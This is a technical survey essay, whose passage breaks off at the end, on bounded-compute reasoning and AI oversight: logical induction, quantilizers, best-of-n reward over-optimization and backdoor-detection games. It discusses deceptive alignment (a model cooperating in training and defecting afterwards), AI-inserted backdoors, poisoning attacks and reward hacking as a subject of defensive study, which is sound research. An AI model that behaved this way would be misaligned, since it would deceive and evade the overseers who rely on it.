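Let φₙ be the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Under the usual definition, Ack(3, 3) is 61, and the 61st decimal digit is a 5, so φ₃ is false. Ack(4, 4) has too many digits to write out in the observable universe. The example uses such distant digits because a trader has time polynomial in n, which is enough to compute the nth digit of π.

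Suppose the market keeps pricing φₙ at 5 cents on day n, and a tenth of these digits are 7s. A trader can buy one share, wait until someone has computed the digit, and then buy a share in a later sentence. After 1,000 settled purchases, it has spent $50 and received about $100. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so its risk stays small. If the price is 15 cents, the trader can sell instead. Either way it exploits the market, so the price of φₙ on day n has to approach 10 cents. Once the digit is known, the price of that φₙ moves to $0 or $1.

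The corresponding theorem assumes that the digits look random to efficient traders, meaning that no efficient method of choosing which days to bet on, even one that uses the market's prices, selects digits whose long-run share of 7s differs from a tenth. This assumption plays the same role as a hardness assumption in cryptography. If someone found a fast way to predict these digits, traders would use it and the prices would have to reflect its predictions.

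Some guarantees don't need this assumption. For example, the prices of the ten possible values of each digit must add up to nearly $1. If all ten together cost 90 cents, a trader who knows nothing about π can buy all ten, and exactly one will pay $1.

### Estimates that no efficient rival can beat

Kosoy avoids the imbalance between the reasoner and its opponents by requiring both to be efficient. Instead of a market that runs forever, there is a yes-or-no question about an input x, such as whether x is prime, and a probability distribution Dₖ over inputs for each size k. Write χ(x) for the true answer, 1 or 0. An efficient program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every efficient program Q, there is a negligible function ε such that

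E[(P(x) − χ(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − χ(x))²] + ε(k),

where both averages are over x drawn from Dₖ. P can be wrong about individual inputs, and its average error can be large, as long as no efficient rival does noticeably better. Squared error is a suitable score because a forecaster who wants to minimise it has to report honest probabilities.

Kosoy proves that if one-way functions exist, then for some questions the best efficient estimate is always ½. One example is whether the parity bit b from the previous section is 1, given f(x) and r. An estimator with unlimited computing time would make no errors, while always answering ½ gives a squared error of exactly ¼.

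Suppose an efficient Q had an error of ¼ − δ. We can assume that its answers lie between 0 and 1, since moving them into that range only reduces the error. Expanding the square gives

E[(Q − b)²] = ¼ + E[(Q − ½)²] − 2E[(Q − ½)(b − ½)],

so E[(Q − ½)(b − ½)] must be at least δ/2. Now guess that b = 1 with probability Q, and that b = 0 otherwise. The guess is right with probability ½ + 2E[(Q − ½)(b − ½)], which is at least ½ + δ. If δ weren't negligible, this would predict b noticeably better than a coin flip, and the Goldreich–Levin theorem would turn it into an efficient method of reversing f. The estimate of ½ is therefore optimal by a reduction, in the same way that a cipher is secure by one.

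Optimal estimates also behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under some technical conditions, when P gives about 30%, the answer is "yes" about 30% of the time. To estimate the probability of L given M, one can divide an optimal estimate for "L and M" by an optimal estimate for M, or look for an optimal estimate on the inputs where M holds. Kosoy proves that these two methods agree as long as M isn't too rare.

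Optimal estimators exist for every question if the program may receive a short string of advice for each input size and the error term may be somewhat looser than negligible. The proof uses the best short program as the advice and doesn't require a way to find it. A more useful theorem covers questions for which an efficient program can generate random inputs together with estimates of the answers that are right on average. The parity question is one of these, because anyone can pick x and r and then compute both f(x) and b. The estimator generates many such examples, tries every program up to a certain short length on them, and uses the one with the smallest squared error.

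Kosoy doubts that every mathematical sentence should have a probability. A calculation whose length is known in advance can settle a bet on whether 7,614,829 is prime, but calculation might never settle a bet that no odd perfect number exists, because no finite search can confirm it. A proof would settle it only for someone who is certain that the axioms are consistent. Logical induction prices such sentences anyway, using plausible worlds to value shares that may never pay out. This covers many more questions, but it is harder to say what would make a particular price wrong.

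### An overseer that knows what the AI knows

In 2019 Paul Christiano proposed a related standard, called ascription universality, for the beliefs of an overseer. Suppose an AI designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. An overseer who doesn't know about the backdoor may approve the design, and training on that approval would then reward the AI for it. To prevent this, the overseer needs to know whatever the AI knows about the design, but doesn't need to be right about everything. Universality is therefore an alignment concept, even though goals aren't part of its definition.

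The definition must first specify what a computation C believes. If a program outputs 1 for the input 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, we might say that it believes the number is prime. If a program plays chess, we might ask which beliefs would make its moves sensible. Christiano accepts every reasonable method of attributing beliefs, and the overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs each method produces.

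"At least as well" can't mean "more accurate about everything", because even learning a true fact will usually make a few of your other beliefs worse. Christiano instead asks whom we would trust. Let E stand for our own expectations, E_A for the overseer's and E_C for those we attribute to the computation. The overseer's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

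E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ].

For example, suppose we learn that the overseer assigns a 5% chance to a backdoor and C assigns a 90% chance. If the overseer dominates C, we should still expect 5%. The facts Φ must also meet a continuity condition, as in logical induction, to avoid paradoxes about beliefs that refer to themselves.

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, so Christiano lets the overseer grow with the computation C. An overseer is universal if, for every C, the version of it matched to C dominates C. Ideally, that version would need only slightly more computing power than C. One candidate is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The hope is that a debate with n rounds dominates any fast computation equivalent to n − 1 rounds of debate. In practice, the debaters might also use the same weights as the network they are discussing.

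Christiano didn't prove that any overseer meets this standard, and thought that none of the practical candidates would without further ideas. One difficulty is that nobody has defined a "reasonable" way of attributing beliefs. A reader objected that a program's outputs don't determine its beliefs unless we also assume something about how rational it is, so the interpreter would be supplying some of the beliefs. The standard also depends on who applies it, because a debate can't be universal from your point of view if you know a fact that its judge doesn't. Christiano suspected that a better definition would remove this dependence, perhaps by defining justified belief directly, but recognised that philosophers had long tried to do this without success.

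It is also unclear how an overseer could keep up with reasoning that works when people don't understand why. Christiano imagines a program that forecasts the stock market by solving an optimization problem over a large matrix. Its forecasts are good, and the other entries of the matrix may contain accurate beliefs about the world. To use them, the overseer would have to work out what each row represents. Christiano hoped that a careful reasoner could do this by searching for the interpretation that best explains the program's success. Still, he was much more worried about cases like this than about AI systems that design other AI systems. A good track record can also mislead, since a program might give true answers to earn trust and exploit it later.

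Even a universal overseer could be fooled by a computation that makes a silly assumption that happens to be true. Dominance implies only that we have no reason to expect this to happen. Christiano thought that was enough, because people worry about AI safety when they have an argument that something will go wrong, and a technique that makes the argument fail addresses the worry.

### What the guarantees cost

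Limiting the opponent has helped most in logical induction, where it replaces a standard that no program can meet with one that a known algorithm meets. But this new standard constrains prices only in the long run. A logical inductor with every price set to zero on day 23 would still be a logical inductor, because traders could make only a finite profit from that day's mistakes. The same is true of any finite number of days, so we can't use the standard alone to decide whether to trust a particular price today.

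There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, and give a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that threshold if the sentence were a theorem. We could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is ever below a threshold after that threshold's day. If the sentence is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something below $1, so we eventually see a price that is too low. This would decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do. So Mercier and colleagues' complaint about converging estimates still applies to individual sentences.

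Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea of weighting many predictors by their success is now common in machine learning. Kosoy's estimators run in polynomial time, but their guarantees are also asymptotic. The computation needed to find one by testing every short program grows quickly, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to try.

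## What if the limit is on how hard the optimizer selects, not on how much it computes?

Logical induction and Kosoy's estimators limit how long an opponent can compute. An optimizer can also be limited in how strongly it selects, meaning how far its choices can depart from a distribution of actions that people already trust. A supercomputer that ranks every possible plan perfectly but picks at random from the better half selects very weakly, while a program that uses little compute can select strongly if it compares a million plans by a crude score and always takes the top one. Guarantees based on weak selection need no hardness assumption, and they hold even if the optimizer has unlimited computing power.

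### Picking at random from the top one percent

The standard example is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It uses a proxy score and a base distribution p over actions, such as the probability that a person in the same situation would take each action. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probabilities in proportion to p. If q = 1, it samples from p, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

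Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. This is 0 for actions below the cut-off and p(a)/q for actions above it, with something in between for an action exactly at the cut-off. So Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any function that is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q)·E_p[c].

If the expected harm under the base distribution is 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.01, the expected harm under the quantilizer is at most 10⁻⁴. The designers don't have to know what c is, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought of. It would also hold if an adversary had written the proxy, because no ranking can raise an action's probability above p(a)/q.

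In the earlier example of a million options, a maximizer always chooses the option with the highest proxy score, which is worthless. A 0.01-quantilizer with a uniform base distribution picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring options, so it chooses the worthless one with probability 1 in 10,000.

No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. Suppose all the harm comes from a single action a. The guarantee then requires Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q. Since any action could be the harmful one, this cap applies to all of them. An optimizer under this cap maximizes its expected score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

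A common objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer, since a maximizer's results would be good enough. A quantilizer can build one too, but at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If people almost never hand a decision to an unrestricted maximizer, a quantilizer that uses human behavior as its base distribution will rarely do so either.

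The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw many actions from the base distribution and pick at random from the best of them. This takes at least about 1/q draws, so it isn't feasible for q = 10⁻¹². Designers could try to avoid this problem by requiring the bound only for harm functions that an efficient program can compute, and training the quantilizer against a second program that searches for one that violates the bound. This would bring back a limit on computation, and the guarantee would no longer cover harms that efficient programs can't detect.

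### The best of n samples

Developers of language models often use a similar method called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model (a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer) scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Consider some bad kind of response that the model writes with probability p. The chosen response can be of this kind only if at least one of the n samples is, so its probability is at most

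1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

With n = 100 and p = 10⁻⁶, this is at most 10⁻⁴, the same bound as for the 0.01-quantilizer. The bound on expected harm is also the same, because the harm of the chosen response can't exceed the total harm of all n responses.

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(Q‖p) = Σ Q(a)·ln(Q(a)/p(a)), which is 0 if Q and p are the same and grows as they separate. Let u be the fraction of the model's responses that score below a given one. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1, as long as no single response is likely. The best of n then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln u under this density is −1/n. So

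D = ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 3.6 for n = 100. Many papers used this formula as if it were exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with just two responses, each with probability ½. However large n is, the most that selection can do is always return the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and keeps growing.

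Best-of-100 and the 0.01-quantilizer both multiply the probability of any response by at most 100, but the quantilizer's choice ranks higher on average, in the top 0.5% by score compared with about the top 1% for best-of-100. The quantilizer also needs more samples. For example, it could draw 10,000 responses and return one of the best 100 at random.

The cap on probabilities protects against rare harms, but a small divergence alone does not. Suppose a model behaves exactly like the base model 99% of the time and otherwise does something that the base model does once in a million times. Its divergence is only about 0.08, far below that of best-of-100, but it does the rare thing 10,000 times as often as the base model. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a model on reward scores and usually penalise its divergence from the original model rather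 than capping individual probabilities.

### A risky base and many steps

A quantilizer can multiply the rate of harm in its base distribution by up to 1/q, so its designers need to know that rate. With q = 0.01, a base harm rate of 1% gives an upper bound of 100%, which is no guarantee. To show by testing alone that the base rate is below one in a million, with 95% confidence, the designers would need about three million trials with no harmful results. If the base distribution comes from a model that imitates people, the model's mistakes also count toward the base rate.

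Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. If a typical decision has an equal chance of gaining or losing 1,000 units, the average result is zero but the expected harm is 500. A 0.01-quantilizer is only guaranteed to keep the expected harm to at most 50,000, and the guarantee doesn't preserve the gains that used to offset the losses.

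Repeated decisions are a bigger problem. An expected harm of 10⁻⁴ per decision adds up to 1 after 10,000 decisions. The harm can be much worse if it comes from a combination of actions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that makes three decisions separately can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by 100³, or a million. A disaster that needs three specific steps and has a base probability of 10⁻⁶ could then become certain.

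An extreme case is a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution is a fair coin flip. Suppose another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. No single trade becomes more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but together the trades could form the code of a dangerous AI. The designers can rule this out by quantilizing once over whole sequences of actions, which keeps the total harm to at most 1/q times the base harm. But the trading program then has to spread the same small amount of selection over all its decisions. The designers can safely quantilize each step separately if they know that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step, but that assumption can fail, as in the trading example.

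### When the errors have heavy tails

A bound on harm doesn't imply that optimization achieves anything useful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when it does. In the paper, the proxy score is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The answer depends on how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if e^(sx)·Pr(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every s > 0, which means extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

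The paper's main theorem covers any base model whose proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For every target M and every ε > 0, there is a model whose average proxy score is above M and whose divergence from the base model is below ε. If the true value is light-tailed, the heavy tail comes from the proxy's error, and as ε shrinks these models become no better in true value than the base model, however high their scores.

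The proof moves a small probability c/t onto responses with scores above a large number t. This raises the average score by about c, and the divergence it costs is roughly

(c/t)·ln(1/Pr(U > t)).

Suppose a response scores above t with probability t⁻³. With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the model has to give a response scoring above t once in 100,000 times, and the divergence is about 0.0003. A larger t makes the divergence smaller. If the probability is e⁻ᵗ instead, which is light-tailed, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10, and increasing t doesn't reduce it.

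The theorem implies that a divergence penalty wouldn't prevent training from finding such a model, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow without limit, in which case the true value might grow too. Developers can also avoid the problem by capping the reward, though this can make the proxy worse. For instance, a trading program with capped rewards would be penalized equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

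Heavy-tailed errors are also a problem when responses are selected by threshold, as in a quantilizer. If X and V are independent, and large errors are sufficiently more common than large true values, the expected true value of responses that score above t approaches the base average as t grows. Nearly every response that passes a very high threshold does so because of its error. A quantilizer with a tiny q would then lose most of its safety guarantee and gain almost no true value over the base average.

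If the error and the true value V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the divergence penalty makes the true value grow without limit. This can fail without independence, even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. For example, let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the error be normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest scores then belong to responses with V between −1 and 1 and large positive errors, so the expected true value falls back to 0 as the score threshold rises.

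Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with both models and 16,000 texts from a chat model with one of them. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a small part of the possible strings, so heavy tails may still exist further out.

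### Accuracy falls as n grows

Best-of-n sampling often gets worse when n is large, even without signs of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because a reward model's errors aren't independent of quality. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced the usual way of studying such over-optimization. In their setup, a "gold" reward model stands in for true quality, and researchers train smaller proxy models on its judgments.

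Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used this design with 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. With some proxies, the gold reward rose and then fell as n increased. In a simpler test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores. Once n reached about 50, a softer rule that sometimes returns a lower-scoring response achieved about 10% more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring one.

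They propose finding the best n by measuring true reward on a sample and stopping at the peak. To justify this, they state a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, whatever the true reward is. The theorem doesn't hold that generally. Suppose a response's true reward is 1 if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.40 for n = 1, 0.61 for n = 3, 0.10 for n = 100 and nearly 1 for n = 10,000. The theorem does hold if true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy score increases. In other cases, a developer who finds one peak can't assume that it is the only one.

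Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, judged responses by whether the answer was correct instead of using a gold model. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote n solutions to each problem, with n up to 512, and a reward model chose one. Yu, Wu and Block also tested a penalty for unusual responses. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and used the network's prediction error to measure how unusual a response was. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

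| Problems | Reward model only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary response worked best, so using the reward model's scores there made results worse. The language model is a small one from 2024, and a stronger model's accuracy might peak at a very different n.

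These results don't contradict the np bound, which limits only outputs that the base model rarely produces. Wrong answers are common, so even n = 2 can make them more frequent if the reward model scores them above correct ones. At n = 512, the bound is below 100% only for events with a base probability under about 0.2%.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a rule that doesn't get worse as n increases. The rule aims to sample from the base model's responses that score above a threshold, which is the same form as a quantilizer. More samples bring its output closer to a fixed distribution, whereas in ordinary best-of-n they make the selection stronger.

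### Does all optimization need a limit?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. A trained system never fully satisfies its stated objective, because the model is finite, its training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best solution. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. Strong enough optimization can turn these gaps into serious failures, and nobody can tell in advance how much optimization that takes. For systems that act on their own, Maier and colleagues expect these failures to lead to a loss of human control.

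The premise that some error always remains is convincing but doesn't establish the conclusion. By the 2ε argument, the danger comes only from errors that are large on at least a few options. Maier and colleagues recognise this, and rely on results showing that, for particular families of distributions, optimization becomes harmful if the error has a heavier tail than the true goal. They call the harmful case a "plausible default" because an AI's behaviour can go wrong in many ways that the objective doesn't mention. This is a reason to worry that the error is heavy-tailed, but it doesn't show that it is.

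Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, explains more precisely when a proxy fails. Suppose the things people care about all compete for the same limited resources, and a proxy ignores some of them. If an optimizer settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, everything the proxy ignores ends up at its lowest possible level. Whether people are then worse off depends on where they started. In one example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither can be negative, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. People who started with x = y = 3 lose, but those who started with x = y = 2 gain slightly. Neth thinks the world usually resembles the first case, because the things we can't measure matter and are not already at their minimum. But the theorem covers only the end of the process and doesn't estimate how soon the harm begins.

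Even if a limit is necessary, it is hard to know where to set it. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. But nobody can tell whether a margin is large enough without knowing where failure begins. Neth considers stopping as soon as things get worse, which works only if people notice the decline in time, know that the optimizer caused it, and can switch the system off.

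A quantilizer avoids this difficulty because its designers need to know only how much harm the base distribution does, not where the proxy fails. But it limits how actions are chosen, and Maier and colleagues are concerned with training, which selects among models. A similar guarantee for training would need a base distribution of models that people already have reason to trust. Models with random parameters are mostly harmless because they can't do anything, and useful ones would be so rare that q would have to be far too small for the bound to guarantee much.

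## What changes when the overseer's computing power is limited too?

Quantilizers and similar rules limit the optimizer. The overseer, meaning the person, program or model that checks an AI system's behaviour, has limits too. An overseer may compute less than the AI it checks, whereas a logical inductor computes far more than the traders it resists. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies one oversight problem under both of cryptography's standards, with an overseer that has unlimited computing time and with an efficient one. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and the overseer has to notice when an input is a trigger.

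### The backdoor game

The game uses a class F of functions that take an n-bit string and output 0 or 1. Such a function could stand for a model that approves or rejects requests. A number ε limits how much the attacker may change.

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, also from F. It must differ from f on x*, but it may differ from f on a random input with probability at most ε.
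4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender says which of the two it received.

The defender sees a complete description of the function and can draw random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method and has unlimited computing power in both versions of the game. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defence method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

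The defender gets a particular input to judge because examining the model alone may be hopeless. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell certain backdoored models from clean ones. But Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan explain in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) that efficient methods can neutralise a backdoor without finding it if the clean model is, for example, a linear function or a low-degree polynomial.

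The trigger x* has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Suppose F contains one function for each string a, which outputs 1 on a and 0 on everything else, and all strings are equally likely. An attacker who knew x* in advance, or could choose it, could take the function for x* as the original and the function for some other random string as the backdoored one, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Whichever pair the defender received, it would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on a single random string, and a random input on which that function outputs 0. The defender could do no better than a coin flip.

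Under the actual rules, the attacker has already committed to the function for some string a. Once the referee draws x*, the only function in F that differs from f at x* is almost certainly the function for x*. The defender can therefore answer "trigger" whenever the output is 1. This raises a false alarm only if the random input equals a, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

### What an unlimited defender can achieve

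For other classes, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the functions are. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions on a line that output 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it can label two different points in all four possible ways. With three points, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. The class with one function per string has VC dimension 1, because none of its functions outputs 1 on two different strings. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

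If F has VC dimension d, the best confidence an unlimited defender can reach is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The proof gives explicit constants. As long as these figures are below one half, the best defender fails with probability at least ½(d − 1)ε and at most 15dε. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the failure probability is of the order of 10⁻³, and more precisely between 0.0005 and 0.015.

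The defender gets this result by predicting what the original function would have output on the suspicious input. In the example, it draws about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and makes the prediction using only these labelled inputs. A known prediction method that uses m − 1 labelled inputs is wrong with probability at most d/m, which is 0.5% here. The defender repeats this many times with new samples, and answers "trigger" if most of the predictions differ from the received function's output on the suspicious input.

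This works because a small sample probably misses the backdoor. Even if the defender received f*, the chance that any of the 200,000 inputs is one where f* and f differ is at most 200,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 20%. So on average, at least 80% of samples are labeled exactly as f would label them, and the majority vote makes the rest harmless. Voting doesn't reliably remove the 0.5% prediction error, because every repetition could get the same input wrong, which is where the 1.5% bound comes from. Samples of two million inputs would allow better predictions but wouldn't help, because most of them could then contain an input where f* and f differ.

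No defender can do much better than this in general. The attacker can take 1,000 points that the functions in F label in every possible way, give 999 of them a probability of 10⁻⁶ each, and give the last one the rest. It then labels the 999 points at random and, if the trigger is among them, flips the trigger's label. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender can only guess. The trigger is one of the 999 points in about one game in 1,000, and the defender loses half of those games.

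A defender with unlimited computing power can do almost as well without learning from samples. It picks a random function from F, strongly favouring those that rarely differ from the one it received, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues think this strategy may be easier to approximate for real models, since it needs only one draw and could start from the existing parameters instead of training a new model.

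### What an efficient defender can achieve

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is less than 1/q(n, 1/δ), for some polynomial q. The definition limits ε because even a defender with unlimited computing power fails if ε is large compared with 1/d.

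If a class of functions can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently. A class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random inputs labelled by any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of new inputs. A defender can replace the exponential-time algorithm with this one and vote as before.

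The converse is false, at least if every program can consult a shared table of random bits. Take 2ⁿ functions whose outputs come from different parts of the table. Any two of them differ on about half of the inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close to f, and a defender who always answers "normal" wins. But no efficient algorithm can learn one of these functions from examples, because its outputs on new inputs are random. In a less trivial variant, each function also has one input with a specially written output. The attacker can then insert a backdoor, but the defender can check the function's description to see whether the suspicious input is the special one. Christiano and colleagues expect that pseudorandom functions could replace the random table, but haven't proved it.

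Decision trees are a more natural class for which defence takes less computation than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a final output, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count how many different bits the tree tests before it reaches a leaf, and answer "trigger" if there are too many. For trees with 1,000 leaves and a failure rate of 1%, the cut-off is 17 bits.

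False alarms are rare because only 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs reach a leaf k questions deep. With k = 17, this is less than 1 in 100,000 per leaf, so fewer than 1% of inputs reach any such leaf.

To see why the defender also catches triggers, suppose x* takes k questions in f and k* in f*. Any input that matches x* on the bits in those questions reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* differ on it too. At least 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵏ*⁾ of all inputs match x* in this way, so 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵏ*⁾ ≤ ε. Because the trigger is random, k is at most 16 with 99% probability. When it is, and ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, 2⁻ᵏ* is at most 2¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, so k* is at least 18 and the defender raises the alarm.

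This check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no samples, whereas any learning algorithm needs many. Christiano and colleagues call it a "mechanistic" defence because it examines how the function reached its output. Such defences are hard to extend to other classes of functions. For example, checking for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs can miss a backdoor in a formula made of "and" and "or" gates. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on a single string, although every gate in it receives each combination of inputs at least one eighth of the time.

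Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for general circuits of polynomial size. A defender with unlimited computing power would win the same game almost every time. The functions in the hard case differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, so with n = 128 and a VC dimension of a million, the unlimited defender would fail with probability below 10⁻³¹.

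The efficient defender has the complete description of the function and lacks only computing time, like an eavesdropper with an encrypted message. But the hardness of the problem here protects the attacker's secret from the overseer, whereas in encryption it protects an honest user's secret from an attacker. Assuming that everyone has limited computing power can therefore make oversight harder. Limiting the attacker to polynomial time wouldn't change the result, because the attack is efficient.

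### Training as the attacker

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI cooperates as long as it appears to be in training and stops cooperating when there are signs that it isn't. The original function corresponds to a model that always cooperates, the backdoored function to the deceptive model, and the trigger to an input that shows training is over. In deceptive alignment, nobody inserts the backdoor on purpose, so the training process corresponds to the attacker.

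The unlimited result seems encouraging because ε is probably small compared with 1/d, which is exactly when an unlimited defender can win. If the two models differed on much more than a fraction 1/d of the training inputs, and the training set were about as large as the number of parameters, they would differ often during training, and training would remove the deceptive behaviour.

However, the method that wins the game may not work on a deceptive model. It relies on a random trigger, but a deceptive model would decide when to defect by reasoning about its situation. It also learns a new model from samples, which is the same kind of learning that produced the deception. The Alignment Research Center concludes that the method probably exploits a flaw in the analogy between the game and deceptive models. A mechanistic defence could do better if it detected the part of the model that works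 out whether it is in training, but researchers have few examples of such defences.

The negative result about circuits is also hard to apply. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction, but trained networks are already very difficult for people to interpret. However, an overseer can observe the whole training process. In the cryptographic case, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger, and a record of training might help in a similar way. The Alignment Research Center suggests studying games in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, or in which the attacker chooses the trigger but the trigger must satisfy a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. In all such games, an unrestricted attacker always wins, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

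In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is an algorithm for learning that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to recover the rule. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

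Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed this rule on 86% to 94% of new lists, and the defender's models recognised it on 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, each number had a secret weight, and whether a list was a trigger depended on the remainder after dividing the weighted sum by 1,024. The attacker's and defender's models both stayed at about 50% on new lists, although the attacker's models classified their own training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy.

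The cryptographic obstacle therefore doesn't arise for this type of attack, but the result assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. It also doesn't cover an attacker who writes directly into the weights. The need for labelled examples is probably the more serious limitation for deceptive alignment, since an overseer may have no examples of defection until after training.

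### Agreement between people and AI systems

An overseer can also compare judgements with an AI until the two agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment this way, with N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective assigns each of the D possible states of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents have different information and may have different prior beliefs. They exchange messages and update their estimates of the scores. They succeed if, for every objective, any two agents' estimates differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

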